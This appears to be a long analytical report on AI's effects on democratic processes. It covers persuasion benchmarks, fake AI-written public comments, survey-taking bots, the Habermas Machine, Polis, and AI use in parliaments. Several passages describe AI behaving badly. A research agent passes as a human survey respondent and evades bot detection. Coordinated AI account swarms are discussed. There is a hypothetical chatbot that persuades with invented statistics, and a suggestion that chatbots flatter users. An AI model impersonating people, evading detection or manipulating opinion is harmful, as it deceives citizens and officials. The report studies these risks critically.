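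Using several companies' models helps only if the models make different mistakes. Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026), in *DeliberationBench*, had Americans discuss policies with six popular models from different companies and found no significant overall difference in how the models changed participants' opinions. But only about 43 people discussed each of the 12 topics with each model, so the study could easily have missed moderate differences.

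Reliance on a few models also gives their owners power. If a change to one model shifts the vote of one user in a thousand, nobody will notice it in their own life, but among ten million users it shifts 10,000 votes. In Christiano's terms, this is informational power. Most citizens lack it, and those with the fewest other sources of information are the most exposed to it.

The same argument can favour chatbots. The employees Christiano describes are vulnerable because good political information doesn't reach them through their work or their friends, and a reliable chatbot could supply it at almost no cost. Christiano himself proposes better schools, stronger unions and more democratic workplaces. He cites evidence that union members know more about economic issues than non-members in the same jobs. Unlike a chatbot, a union also gives its members other people to argue with, and no single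 company can change what they all hear at once.

### Comparing chatbots with deliberation

Hewitt and colleagues wanted a standard for good influence that people with different politics could accept, and took it from deliberative polls. Organisers of these polls survey a random sample of citizens and give them balanced briefing material. The citizens discuss the issues in small groups, question experts who disagree with each other, and then answer the same survey questions again. If talking to a chatbot changes people's opinions in a similar way, Hewitt and colleagues argue, that is some initial reason to think the chatbot's influence is acceptable.

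The study used 65 proposals from four American polls conducted between 2019 and 2023. Half of the topics were about tax, benefits, energy and voting rules, and the other half were about how chatbots should behave. The study recruited 4,088 participants through Prolific. About three quarters of them discussed one topic with a model that had not been instructed to persuade them, and the rest chatted with a model about travel. The policy conversations lasted ten minutes on average, and 44 per cent of the participants who had them said that the chatbot had changed their views.

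Proposals that had gained support in the deliberative polls also tended to gain support after the chatbot conversations. This held for both the political questions and those about chatbots, but there was no sign of it among people who had talked about travel. The agreement therefore seems to come from discussing the issue, not just from using a chatbot or answering the same questions twice.

But the two processes affected disagreement differently. Averaged across the questions, the gap between the typical Democrat's and the typical Republican's opinion shrank by 0.31 points on a 0-to-10 scale in the deliberative polls, but barely changed (up by 0.03) after the chatbot conversations. The polls also brought opinions closer together overall. Opinions became slightly more spread out after the chatbot conversations, though not clearly more than in the travel group. Hewitt and colleagues suggest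 that chatbots may flatter their users, while citizens talking to each other disagree, but they did not test this explanation.

Agreement with the polls is reassuring about ordinary chatbots, but it can't show that their influence is benign. Hewitt and colleagues describe their standard as one for the process of changing people's minds, yet they compare the results. If a deliberative poll raised support for nuclear power, a chatbot that raised it by inventing safety statistics would also do well on the benchmark. The friends who secretly posted articles about calories also got the result the drinker preferred. Hewitt and colleagues accept that quite different processes may produce similar changes of opinion, and they advise against training models to match the polls.

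Chatbots might also move opinion in the same direction as deliberative polls because both leave out the same considerations. The experts who prepare a poll's briefing material have to choose what to include, and the models were trained on a great deal of text by similar experts. The benchmark won't detect omissions that the two share. Disagreement with the polls doesn't prove harm either, because a chatbot may draw on evidence that has appeared since 2019.

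The benchmark would be more informative if researchers first tested whether it distinguishes honest persuasion from manipulation. They could run the same conversations with two chatbots, one told to use only true claims and the other told to persuade by any means, including false claims. If both matched the polls equally well, the benchmark would not be able to make that distinction.

A more direct test of autonomy would be to tell people afterwards which claims were false and how the chatbot had chosen its arguments, then ask for their opinions again. Those who changed back would show that the chatbot's influence had depended on something they reject. Those who kept their new opinions would be harder to interpret, because they might have found the remaining arguments good enough or come to see the opinions as their own, as users of the biased writing assistants perhaps did.

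## Can officials still tell what the public wants?

Officials can still find out what the public wants, but the number of letters, comments or posts on one side is now a much less reliable measure of public opinion. AI can write them at almost no cost, and legislators and survey companies often can't tell AI-written text from the work of real people. There is much less evidence that fake participation has changed a government decision.

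### What effort used to show

Governments learn about public opinion between elections in four main ways. Citizens write to their representatives, agencies publish proposals for public comment (a consultation), pollsters question a sample of people, and politicians and their staff follow arguments on social media.

Letters, polls and social media helped officials judge what the public wanted because taking part required effort. Someone who spent an hour on a letter about air pollution probably cared about it, and a legislator who got 200 such letters could assume that roughly 200 people felt the same. Pollsters could assume that anyone who gave sensible answers to 20 questions was a person who had read them. A long and varied history of posts suggested that a real person ran a social media account.

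The effort people put into contacting officials was always an imperfect signal of what the public wants. Template letters and online petitions reduced that effort long before chatbots. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission received 22 million comments on internet regulation, and New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake. Relying on effort also favoured people with spare time and confidence in their writing.

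One person would need about ten years of full-time work to write 20,000 different letters at an hour each, but a language model can write them in an afternoon. People who care only a little can now write to officials too, which widens participation but makes a letter weaker evidence of strong feeling. Language models also make it practical for a single organisation to pose as thousands of citizens.

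### Letters to legislators

In 2020 Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner, political scientists at Cornell University, tested whether American state legislators respond differently to letters written by AI than to letters written by people. Students wrote left-wing and right-wing letters on gun control, reproductive rights, education, health care, policing and taxes. The researchers used these to train GPT-3, then OpenAI's most advanced language model, which produced hundreds more. They sent about 35,000 emails to 7,200 legislators, choosing at random who received which kind, and counted the replies.

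In Brookings' *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement*, Kreps and Kriner report that legislators answered human-written letters only about 2 percentage points more often than AI-written ones, and they found no difference on three of the issues. Gothamist's *Politicians can't tell the difference between AI chatbots and human constituents* adds that human letters got more replies on policing, reproductive rights and taxes, while AI letters got more on education. The two accounts are compatible if the gap on education was small enough to be due to chance.

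A reply doesn't prove that anyone thought the sender was real. Many offices presumably send every constituent a standard answer, and some replied despite doubting the letter. One legislator asked "Rebecca" why she had called herself a single father. The experiment also didn't test whether the letters influenced legislators' votes. But newer models write far better than GPT-3, so a repeat of the experiment would probably not find a larger gap.

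### Comments on a clean air rule

A well-documented case of AI-assisted comments comes from Southern California. The South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air quality for more than 17 million people, spent nearly two years on rules that would have put fees on gas water heaters and furnaces. The fees were meant to reduce smog by encouraging people to buy electric ones. The agency received more than 20,000 comments against the rules, and its board rejected the rules 7 to 5 in June 2025.

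The Los Angeles Times later found that the comments had come through CiviClick, a company that sells an "AI-powered" platform for advocacy campaigns. A public affairs consultant with ties to industry had hired it, according to Canary Media's *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?*

Using AI to write a letter isn't deceptive if the person who signs it agrees with it. The more serious accusation is that the campaign used people's names without their consent. CleanTechnica's *Advocates Call on California Attorney General, LA District Attorney to Investigate AI* (2026) reports that when agency staff contacted a sample of the supposed senders, at least three denied writing or knowing about the messages. The agency told Government Technology that too few people had replied to draw a conclusion. The denials suggest that some of the 20,000 comments were false, but they don't show how many.

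Nobody has shown that the comments decided the vote either, despite headlines such as KFI AM 640's *20,000 AI-Written Emails Stopped A Law* (2026). One changed vote would have produced a tie, so even a small influence could have mattered, but board members may have had other reasons to vote no. Environmental groups asked prosecutors to investigate in February 2026, and state lawmakers joined them in March, according to CleanTechnica's *California Lawmakers Urge Attorney General to Investigate AI Astroturf Campaign* (2026). It was still unclear then who had paid for the campaign and whether it had broken the law.

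### AI respondents in surveys

Polls should be harder to fake than letters when the pollster decides whom to ask. But many online surveys let people sign up to answer for money, and an AI system can sign up too.

Sean Westwood, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, built an AI agent that answers online surveys while posing as a person. In a 2025 paper he reported that it escaped detection 99.8 per cent of the time. 404 Media's *A Researcher Made an AI That Completely Breaks the Online Surveys* reports that it got past the full range of current bot-detection methods. Westwood concludes that researchers can no longer assume a coherent answer comes from a human, according to the abstract in DC Sociological Society's *An AI threat to online survey research?* (2025). He also warns in Euronews' *AI poses 'existential threat' to polling, mimicking human responses almost perfectly* (2025) that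 anyone could easily program such agents to push results in one direction.

In a poll of 1,000 people split 51 to 49, adding just 21 fake answers would put the losing side ahead. A careful reader wouldn't rely on such a narrow lead anyway, because the margin of error is about 3 points. The greater danger is that someone adds fake answers favoring the same side to many polls, because that bias would remain in an average of the polls even though chance errors tend to cancel out.

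Westwood showed that AI can pass as a survey participant, but not that it often does. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) argue that he overstated the threat and mixed up separate risks. The journal that published Westwood's paper rejected their reply, and two of the five researchers who wrote it either work for or have advised Prolific, the website that supplied participants for many of the persuasion experiments. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes another study, also with authors from Prolific, that found AI had not yet infiltrated survey data in this way. A researcher not involved in that study called it "rigorous".

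So far, people seem to be a bigger problem for online surveys than bots. In the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, the researcher Litman describes a worldwide industry of people who fill in surveys for money. He found that answers that looked as if bots had written them came from people abroad who spoke little or no English.

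Real survey participants also use AI. In a survey reported in *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses* (Zhang, Xu and Alvero, 2025), 34 per cent of participants said they had used a language model to help answer open-ended questions. AI-written answers tended to be more alike than human ones. A survey can therefore make opinion look more uniform than it is, even when every participant is real.

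### Coordinated AI accounts

The evidence on social media is more speculative. In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (2025, published in *Science* in 2026), Schroeder, Cha and colleagues warn about swarms, which are groups of AI-controlled accounts that work towards a shared goal. Each account keeps the same identity over time, but the accounts write different things and adapt to people's reactions. Swarms need little human supervision and can operate on several platforms.

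Schroeder and colleagues predict that a swarm could make a fringe demand look popular with people on both left and right. Citizens might then change their own views to fit in, and an official following the debate would see what looked like agreement among unconnected people. Swarms could also harass critics out of public life. The researchers present these harms as possibilities that depend partly on how social media companies respond.

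The cases they document are more limited. Faked audio and video appeared in the 2024 campaigns in Taiwan, India, Indonesia and the United States. A pro-Kremlin network called Pravda copies articles across hundreds of websites that few people visit, apparently so that language models will learn from them. None of these cases amounts to a full swarm or shows a government misjudging public opinion.

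Researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout from Russia's 2016 Twitter operation, the best-measured example from before generative AI. Only 1 per cent of users saw 70 per cent of the content. Schroeder and colleagues reply that people ran that operation, and that AI would make one cheaper and faster. But the posts would still need readers, and campaign chatbots had trouble attracting an audience in 2026.

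### When software reads the responses

The UK government runs about 600 consultations a year, and some attract more than 100,000 responses. Analysing one by hand can take months and cost up to £100,000 in consultants' fees, according to *Processing consultation responses to support policymaking*, a government web page. The government's Incubator for AI therefore built a tool called Consult, which lists the themes in all the answers to a question. Officials can edit the list, and Consult then assigns each answer to one or more themes.

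In 2025 the Independent Water Commission used Consult in its review of water regulation in England and Wales. The UK government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers' money and delivers greater government efficiency* reports that the tool sorted over 50,000 responses in about two hours for £240, and that experts then spent 22 hours checking the results. In an earlier trial, checking a response typically took 23 seconds. At that rate, the experts could have checked about 3,400 responses in 22 hours.

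The Independent Water Commission (2025) received 50,114 responses, 48,345 of them through four organised campaigns. Two of these campaigns, with 4,146 responses between them, didn't follow the Commission's questionnaire, so staff considered them separately. Policy experts individually read the long submissions from water companies, regulators and charities, but most members of the public had no assurance that a person would read theirs.

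Evaluations usually measure how well such a tool agrees with human reviewers by a score called F1, which runs from 0 to 1. It combines recall (the share of the reviewer's themes that the tool found) with precision (the share of the tool's themes that the reviewer accepts):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If a reviewer assigns two themes to an answer and the tool finds only one of them, recall is 0.5, precision is 1 and F1 is 0.67.

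On the water responses, Consult scored 0.79 and 0.82 against two groups of reviewers, and the groups scored 0.74 against each other. The government also advertises that Consult agreed with at least one group almost 83 per cent of the time, compared with 55 per cent agreement between the groups. This second comparison is unfair to the reviewers because Consult could match either group, while each group could match only the other.

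Scores also tend to be higher when reviewers see the tool's answer first. The Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025) reports that a similar tool scored 0.75 when compared with the work of people who had sorted the responses independently. When researchers started from the tool's labels and corrected them, it scored 0.93. The two tests used different sets of questions, so automation bias may not explain the whole gap.

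Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025) reports an even larger jump in a consultation on disability benefits, which included responses collected by a campaign website. On those responses, Consult scored about 0.42 and 0.46 against two reviewers, who scored 0.48 against each other. In a second round with one reviewer per response, Consult scored 0.86. A change this large suggests that the score depends heavily on how the reviewers work.

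### How sorting by theme can lose objections

Suppose a ministry proposes to send all benefit letters by email. Nine thousand people write in to say that email is convenient or that they prefer paper. One prison teacher points out that the prisoners she teaches have no email. If she is right, the ministry has to change its plan, even if few people mention the problem. But a ranking of common themes could easily omit her objection or include it only under a general heading such as "problems with access".

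The clearest evidence that this can happen comes from a Scottish consultation on non-surgical cosmetic procedures, which received about 2,000 responses. *Consult Evaluation* (Makinson, Lowe et al., 2025) compared Consult's labels with those of officials who reviewed them. The officials marked answers as "Other", meaning outside the listed themes, 793 times, while Consult did so 47 times. In about a third of the cases where officials added "Other", they also removed the label "No Reason Given". Consult had recorded these people as giving no reason, but they may well have given an unusual one.

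Some of the 793 labels were mistakes or only marked a negative tone. The reviewers later noticed that most of the missing themes had been on Consult's original long list. These themes were lost when the tool shortened the list. Keeping more of the long list would be an easy improvement.

In the disability benefits consultation, about 3,200 of the answers checked in the main round (4.5 per cent) fitted none of the listed themes. The rate was almost the same for people with and without a disability, so the list showed no sign of neglecting disabled people in particular. The Incubator for AI concludes, probably rightly, that no common theme was missing. That doesn't help the prison teacher, though, and the test of whether themes kept their ranking excluded any theme found in under 5 per cent of answers.

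The transport department's tool found 124 of the 165 themes that people had identified without it, or 75 per cent. As a sensible precaution, it also searches separately for rare points that might matter for policy, and officials review the results. Human analysts miss objections too, because they often draw up their themes from 100 to 200 responses and, in large consultations, may never read the rest.

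### What an audit should measure

An audit needs to track individual objections as well as overall agreement. Auditors could add a few dozen unusual but valid objections to a copy of the responses and count how many reach the summary that goes to the minister. They could also have people read a random sample of the answers labelled "No Reason Given", with the label hidden. They could then check whether the tool loses more objections from people who write in poor English. The transport department found no evidence of such differences between demographic groups.

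Officials who read only a random sample of responses can miss rare objections. If 1 per cent of people mention a point, an official who reads 300 responses has a 95 per cent chance of seeing it. If only five people in 50,000 mention it, the chance is 3 per cent. This risk matters more as officials read less, and the UK government has announced that it will use the AI tool Consult on major consultations without officials reviewing every response.

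### Simulated publics

Some researchers ask a language model to answer as particular kinds of people would, instead of surveying the public. In a 2024 study, Joon Sung Park and colleagues interviewed 1,052 Americans for two hours each and gave a model the transcripts. The model predicted their answers to a standard social survey 85 per cent as accurately as the participants reproduced their own answers two weeks later. That accuracy is impressive, but it required interviewing every person.

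Simulations based on short descriptions do less well. James Bisbee and colleagues, also in 2024, had ChatGPT answer as people of a given age, gender, race, party and so on. Its average answers were close to those in a major American election survey, but they varied too little from person to person. Small changes to the instructions altered the results, and so did repeating the exercise a few months later. Verasight's *Solving the "existential threat of large language models to online survey research"* (2025) also warns that AI agents don't answer opinion questions as people do, though Verasight is a survey company and has an interest in that conclusion.

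Both studies used models that are now old, and newer ones may do better. Simulation could help a ministry test a questionnaire before sending it out. When opinion has just changed, simulation is a poor substitute for asking people, because the model may have learned only from older material.

### Identity checks, limits and random samples

Checking identities would address the most serious accusation in California, that the campaign used people's names without asking them. An agency could email every commenter and count only those who confirm. But some honest people would miss the email, and stricter checks would exclude more of them. Schroeder and colleagues note that millions of internet users have no identity documents, that fingerprint or face checks threaten privacy, and that criminals can take over verified accounts. Whistleblowers and dissidents also depend on anonymity. The researchers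 suggest letting people post anonymously after proving to the platform who they are.

Limiting each person to one submission requires some form of identity check, so it has the same drawbacks as those checks. It would stop one person from sending a thousand letters, but a well-funded group could still recruit a thousand willing supporters, which is a normal part of politics.

Banning AI-written submissions would be worse. People with little time, a disability or limited English may need the help, and officials can't reliably tell who has used AI, so they would falsely accuse some people. It makes more sense to forbid impersonation and ask organisers to disclose when they use AI.

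Random samples are the best way to measure how many people support a policy. A pollster who chooses 1,000 people at random and contacts them by post or in person can estimate support to within about 3 percentage points, and a campaign can't change the result by sending more letters. This costs more than an online survey. Many of those chosen will refuse, and some may let a chatbot fill in the form. Organisers can also bring such a sample together to deliberate, with or without help from AI.

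But a random sample would almost certainly miss the prison teacher. Officials therefore need open consultations to collect arguments and random samples to count support. The transport department already advises its staff not to treat the share of responses that mention a theme as a share of the public, because people choose whether to respond. If officials followed that advice everywhere, 20,000 generated letters would count for little more than one good letter. Elected politicians may find this harder than civil servants do, because if even a tenth of those letters came from real voters, that could be 2,000 people.

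## Can AI help citizens deliberate and agree?

AI can help a few people who disagree find a statement that most of them accept, and it can show where thousands of people from opposing camps agree. There is much less evidence that it helps people reason together or that governments act on the results.

Consultations and polls mostly collect opinions that people already have. When people deliberate, they hear other views and the reasons for them before they decide, so officials have some reason to give the outcome more weight. But deliberation is slow and expensive. A citizens' assembly, in which randomly chosen citizens discuss an issue and make recommendations, can take several weekends and offers good discussion to only a tiny part of the public. The political scientist James Fishkin argues that it is hard to combine mass participation, equal influence and careful discussion. A referendum,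 for example, gives everyone an equal vote but doesn't require anyone to discuss the question. In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) ask whether AI could make the three easier to combine.

### How the Habermas Machine works

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, built a mediator out of language models and named it the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher. It deals with each person privately, and the participants never talk to each other. Suppose five people discuss whether to lower the voting age to 16:

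1. Each person writes a short opinion with reasons, about 65 words on average.
2. One model drafts many possible group statements from the five opinions.
3. Another model, trained on the rankings of earlier participants, predicts how each of the five would rank the drafts.
4. The system treats the predictions as votes in an election and passes on the drafts that do best.
5. The five people rank these drafts themselves, and each writes a criticism of the winner.
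6. The system drafts revised statements that take account of the criticisms. The group ranks them, then chooses between the original winner and the revised one.

One question takes about 15 minutes. The simulated election in steps 3 and 4 contributed most to the popularity of the statements.

Someone has to choose the rule for counting votes, and different rules favour different people. Suppose four members rate draft A 9 out of 10 and the fifth rates it 1, while all five rate draft B 6. Draft A has the higher average (7.4) and wins a vote four to one. Draft B wins if the aim is to please the least satisfied member. DeepMind tested rules of both kinds in an earlier system, then chose ranked voting for the Habermas Machine. Cohen and Kugelberg (2025), in *AI Mediators May Change Deliberative Outcomes*, worry that participants may trust the machine because it seems objective, without understanding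 design choices like this one.

### What the experiments found

*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) tested the system on 5,734 adults in the United Kingdom. Most were recruited through a research website, and only 200 were chosen to be representative of the population.

The researchers also compared the AI with human mediators in 75 groups. One member of each group served as mediator, after some training and with the promise of a bonus for statements the group preferred. The groups preferred the AI's statement 56 per cent of the time and the human's 44 per cent. The AI's statements were slightly longer (126 words on average, compared with 105), but they still received more agreement after the researchers adjusted for length. Outside raters found them clearer and more informative, though not clearly fairer as summaries.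 The result shows a modest lead over members of the public who had a little training and no chance to revise their statements after criticism. The AI's bigger practical advantage is speed, since it needed seconds and the humans needed several minutes.

The round of criticism helped. Across three further sets of groups, members preferred the revised statement to the original 64 to 68 per cent of the time. To test whether people simply liked whichever text they had worked on longest, the researchers also compared machine-written revisions based on the criticisms with machine-written statements produced without them. Groups ranked the revisions higher.

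The researchers measured division by subtracting the minority's share of the group from the majority's, so a higher score means less division. A group split four to one scores 60 points, and a group split three to two scores 20. Scores rose by about 8 points on average after the discussions. In a group of five, one person moving from the minority to the majority adds 40 points, so the average rise is equivalent to one extra person changing sides in every fifth discussion.

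Division stayed the same when 372 people read and rated each other's opinions without seeing a group statement, so reading other people's views was not enough to produce this change. But these people didn't talk to each other, so nobody knows how the machine compares with an ordinary discussion led by a good chair. Groups also seemed to converge similarly when they preferred the human mediator's statement, so the method of drafting a common text may matter more than who drafts it.

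The machine's statements reflected minority opinions as well as the majority's. People in the minority made up 29 per cent of a divided group on average, and their opinions had 29 per cent of the weight in the first statement and 36 per cent in the revised one. Opinions still moved towards the majority more often than away from it.

A virtual citizens' assembly of 200 representative participants met for three one-hour sessions. Support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39 to 51 per cent, and support for reducing the prison population rose from 60 to 75 per cent. Opinions on Brexit did not change. Unlike most citizens' assemblies, this one had no expert witnesses. The AI doesn't check facts, so a misinformed group may agree on a misinformed statement.

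### Do people reason together, or just accept the wording?

No independent team seems to have repeated these experiments, and critics have questioned what they measure. Flechtner (2026) argues in *The Deliberative Deficit* that rankings can't show whether a group has worked through its differences or merely received an acceptable text.

He suggests using the Deliberative Reason Index, a measure from political science. Before and after a discussion, participants rate a list of considerations (such as "nuclear waste is unfair to future generations") and rank several policies. Researchers then calculate how similar each pair of participants is in their ratings and in their rankings. The index is high when the two similarities match. Two people who share concerns but favour opposite policies therefore lower the score, while two who disagree about both can still raise it, because they at least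 understand the disagreement in the same way. Nobody has published such a test of the Habermas Machine, and it would be fairly cheap to add to the next experiment.

Flechtner used the index on groups made up only of AI agents. The index rose by about 0.03 after their discussions, compared with 0.10 in human assemblies. The agents' opinions also initially spanned about a third of the human range. Since no people took part, the study provides little evidence about AI that mediates between humans. It is stronger evidence against letting AI agents deliberate on citizens' behalf, as the Habermolt platform does.

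Shao (2026), in *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, recreated 100 human discussions of a logic puzzle with AI agents, each of which started from one participant's answer. In two follow-up analyses that made the comparison fairer, the AI groups' rate of full agreement was 34 to 44 percentage points higher than the human groups'. Agreement among the AI agents was also a poor indicator of whether their answer was correct.

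AI can also play a smaller role by chairing a live discussion without writing its conclusion. The evidence is mixed. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026), groups deciding how to divide money between charities were equally satisfied with and without an AI facilitator. *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (2025) found no meaningful difference in how much people felt they had contributed or influenced the decision, and participants rated the AI as more distracting than a human facilitator. An AI chair might matter more where some people rarely get to speak. Summerfield and colleagues describe a study of discussions between Afghan men and women in which AI participation widened the range of ideas that women contributed.

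### How Polis finds agreement

Polis, a free online tool released in 2012, is designed for much larger groups and can work without a language model. Participants write short statements and vote agree, disagree or pass on other people's. They can't reply to each other, which prevents personal attacks but also argument.

The software places people who vote alike close together on a map and divides them into groups. It doesn't ask about party or age, so the groups come only from the votes. It then looks for statements that have support in every group. For each group it calculates

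(agreements + 1) / (votes + 2)

and multiplies the results together. The added 1 and 2 stop a handful of votes from producing an extreme figure. If only one person in a group has voted on a statement and that person agrees, the group's figure is 2/3 instead of 1.

Suppose 100 people form one group of 80 and another of 20, and everyone votes on two statements.

| Statement | Agree in the group of 80 | Agree in the group of 20 | Overall support | Score |
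|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 76 | 4 | 80% | 77/82 × 5/22 = 0.21 |
| B | 56 | 14 | 70% | 57/82 × 15/22 = 0.47 |

Statement A would win an ordinary vote, but B ranks higher on Polis because 70 per cent of each group supports it. Polis multiplies the two groups' levels of support, so strong support in one group can't make up for rejection in the other.

The formula gives each group equal weight regardless of size, which protects minorities but also gives them a great deal of power. If all 80 people in the larger group agree with a statement and all 20 in the smaller group disagree, the statement scores 0.04. A small organised bloc could therefore give a low score to any statement it dislikes, and so could someone with a set of fake accounts that vote alike. The score also depends on the number of groups. With 70 per cent support in each group, a statement scores about 0.49 if there are two groups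 and 0.24 if there are four, so scores from different consultations aren't comparable.

### What happened to the results in Taiwan and Kentucky

Taiwan is the best-known example of a government using Polis. After the student protests of 2014, civic volunteers worked with officials to set up vTaiwan, a process for discussing new laws on technology. In 2015, participants used it to discuss whether to allow Uber. They found points that both supporters and opponents of the company accepted, and the government drew on these for new rules in 2016. But the dispute continued. Uber suspended its service in February 2017 after parliament sharply raised the fines for unlicensed transport, and returned in April working with licensed vehicle-hire companies.

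vTaiwan's organisers say that 80 per cent of the 26 issues it discussed, or about 21, led to government action, which can mean less than a law. The discussions may not have caused that action, since ministries may have been most willing to take part when they already intended to act. The government has no legal duty to follow the results.

A larger share of the public, about a tenth of residents, took part when the county around Bowling Green, Kentucky, used Polis in 2025 to gather ideas for a 25-year plan. They produced 3,940 distinct ideas, of which 2,370 had more than 80 per cent support among those who voted.

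This is encouraging in a country as divided as the United States, but it gives the county little help in choosing among the 2,370 ideas, and the county can't carry out all of them. People voted on each idea separately, so someone could support a new park, better roads and lower taxes without saying which they would give up. The votes also don't measure how satisfied people were with the process or how it affected law. A long-term plan doesn't require the county to fund anything in it, and any effect on policy may take years to appear.

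### Whether agreement hides conflict

Landlords and tenants may agree that homes should be affordable and well maintained, yet strongly disagree about limiting rents. A process that searches for agreement could report the shared view and leave out the dispute that parliament has to settle. Palomo Hernández (2025), in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, argues that the Habermas Machine overvalues agreement and reduces citizens to writing and rating opinions in private. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* argues more broadly that deliberative approaches tend to ignore the competition for power between organised factions. For example, a union and an employers' association may fully understand each other and still want different things.

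Tessler and his co-authors reply that a group statement can describe a disagreement, and that people may endorse it as a fair account without sharing every view in it. They may, but training a system to maximise approval can favour statements that avoid the disagreement. DeepMind's researchers warn that the system might produce short, bland statements in large groups.

Asking for more than one statement would help. *Habermolt* points out that Polis maps disagreement instead of reducing opinions to a single text, so organisers can publish the most divisive statements next to the most widely supported ones. Summerfield and colleagues describe using language models to write a set of statements that together represent the range of opinion in a group. A minister would then see, for example, that tenants and landlords agree about repairs but disagree about rent, which is more useful than a single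 statement that everyone accepts.

### Who sets the question and who takes part

Whoever chooses the question can shape the answer before any discussion starts. DeepMind used a language model to generate questions and then removed those likely to provoke offensive comments. This filter is sensible in an experiment with paid volunteers, but it would probably exclude some of the most important political disputes. In Kentucky, volunteers screened the ideas and removed any that were repetitive, off-topic or obscene. Participants can write their own statements on Polis, which gives them more influence over the agenda than the Habermas Machine does. Organisers could also publish what they removed and why.

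Human organisers can slant an assembly too, but a bias in one widely used system would recur in every assembly that used it.

Getting a representative group to take part is a harder problem. Even a tenth of a county's residents can be unrepresentative if they chose themselves, and a Cooperative AI Foundation article, *Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives*, notes that AI deliberation tools process far more contributions but only modestly widen the range of people who contribute. Random selection helps, as in DeepMind's assembly of 200, but AI may give some of those selected a new reason to decline. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in deliberation*, call this the "AI penalty". *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a study in which people were less willing to join a discussion facilitated by AI, especially if they were sceptical of the technology.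 An assembly on regulating AI could therefore underrepresent people who distrust it.

One way to limit this is to give AI a modest role that sceptics might accept. *Understanding what citizens think about Antimicrobial Resistance* reports on deliberative polls in six middle-income countries, where an AI-assisted platform ran video discussions in groups of 8 to 10. It managed the speaking queue, encouraged quiet people to talk and intervened when someone was rude. A human moderated the sessions with experts, and the process did not require an AI to write the group's conclusion.

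Nobody has tested the Habermas Machine on groups of more than five. To include 1,000 people, Tessler, Evans and colleagues suggest dividing them into 100 tables of ten, finding a common statement at each table, and then combining the statements in two further rounds. Participants could inspect the text at every stage. Views held by small minorities could disappear early. If 50 of the 1,000 people hold a view and are seated at random, about 60 of the tables will have nobody who holds it. Organisers would need a way to carry rare objections forward, as officials need to when software sorts consultation responses.

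### Making governments respond

A government can praise a deliberation and then do nothing with its results. Better software can't prevent this, and making deliberations cheap to run could make it worse by letting ministers hold one whenever they want to appear to be listening. Giving the results legal force would create a different problem, because voters can't remove the participants in an online discussion as they can a parliament.

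Ireland found a way between these extremes without AI. Its citizens' assembly recommended changing the constitutional ban on abortion, a parliamentary committee examined the recommendations, and voters decided the matter in a 2018 referendum. The assembly had influence because its report went to people with the authority to act and the duty to consider it. A government that uses Polis or an AI mediator could promise in advance to answer each leading proposal by a fixed date and give reasons for any it rejects. Parliament could then question the minister about the answers.

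## What happens to parliamentary work when members use AI?

AI can help members of parliament answer more constituents, check draft laws and prepare better questions, but it also lets them submit speeches, amendments and questions that nobody has thought through. Results from AI-detection software suggest that the use of AI in parliaments has grown quickly since 2024. Because the software detects only a chatbot's wording, it can't show who formed the views expressed.

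Staff have long written much of what members say and sign. For each parliamentary task, it therefore matters which part needs the member's own judgment, and whether the member still does that part when using AI.

### Representing constituents

People write to their representatives for help with late benefits, visas and hospital appointments. Staff in the US Congress now use AI to sort this mail, according to The Washington Post's *Chatbots are doing the work of Congress with little oversight*. They also use it to write speeches and news releases, prepare questions for hearings and draft amendments. The House of Representatives bought 6,000 licences for Microsoft's Copilot in 2025, and about half are in use.

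Members with few staff probably gain the most from AI. Amber Hulse, a state senator in South Dakota, has no full-time staff and uses AI for almost everything, including constituents' emails. Sarah Hall, a British Labour MP, told The Economist that each half hour saved on speechwriting is another half hour for her constituents. No published study seems to have checked whether members spend the saved time on constituents.

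Members who use AI to answer their mail could learn less from it. Suppose 40 people complain about the same benefits office over six months. A caseworker who reads every letter may notice that the office keeps losing forms, and the member can then raise this with the minister. If AI drafts the replies and staff check only the wording, nobody notices the lost forms. But AI could also search the letters for common complaints, and might well do this better than a busy caseworker.

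Software suppliers can limit political work too. The House's version of Copilot does not generate criticism of a party or politician, although criticism is a large part of an opposition member's job. Staff can use other approved chatbots, but the companies that supply them also decide what those chatbots will write.

### How much parliamentary text AI writes

In September 2026, The Economist used Pangram, a commercial AI detector, to estimate that AI had drafted one in ten words spoken in British parliamentary debates, up from almost none in 2024. More than half of MPs barely used AI for speeches, while a minority used it heavily. Pangram flagged Australian and Canadian members' speeches at three times the British rate, and US House members' speeches at a slightly lower rate than that. The New Zealand House and the US Senate had the lowest rates in the sample. British ministers and party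 leaders, who have professional speechwriters, rarely gave speeches that seemed AI-written.

In the Netherlands, the weekly De Groene Amsterdammer and the journalism platform Investico used the same detector, Pangram, on opening statements in debates. Qazinform's *AI in parliament?* reports that 68 of the 150 members of the lower house had given speeches containing AI-generated text. The journalists ignored texts that Pangram rated as less than half AI-generated, so the true number may be higher. All 68 admitted using AI, but said it mainly helped them improve sentences, shorten texts or refine arguments.

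Suvanto, McGlinchey and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts*, built their own detector for texts from the United Kingdom and Sweden. The Swedish texts are motions, which are formal proposals from members. The UK texts are written statements from Hansard, the official record, according to the paper's description of its data. Elsewhere the paper calls both sets motions, and some news reports call them speeches. Ministers use written statements to announce policy or report to parliament, and one example in the paper, on what the UK achieved at a whaling conference, sounds like a minister's text. The UK results therefore probably show more about ministers' departments than about ordinary members.

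| Texts | What the figure measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| British debates, 2026 | Share of words drafted by AI | 10% |
| Dutch opening statements | Share of members with at least one speech rated at least half AI-generated | 45% |
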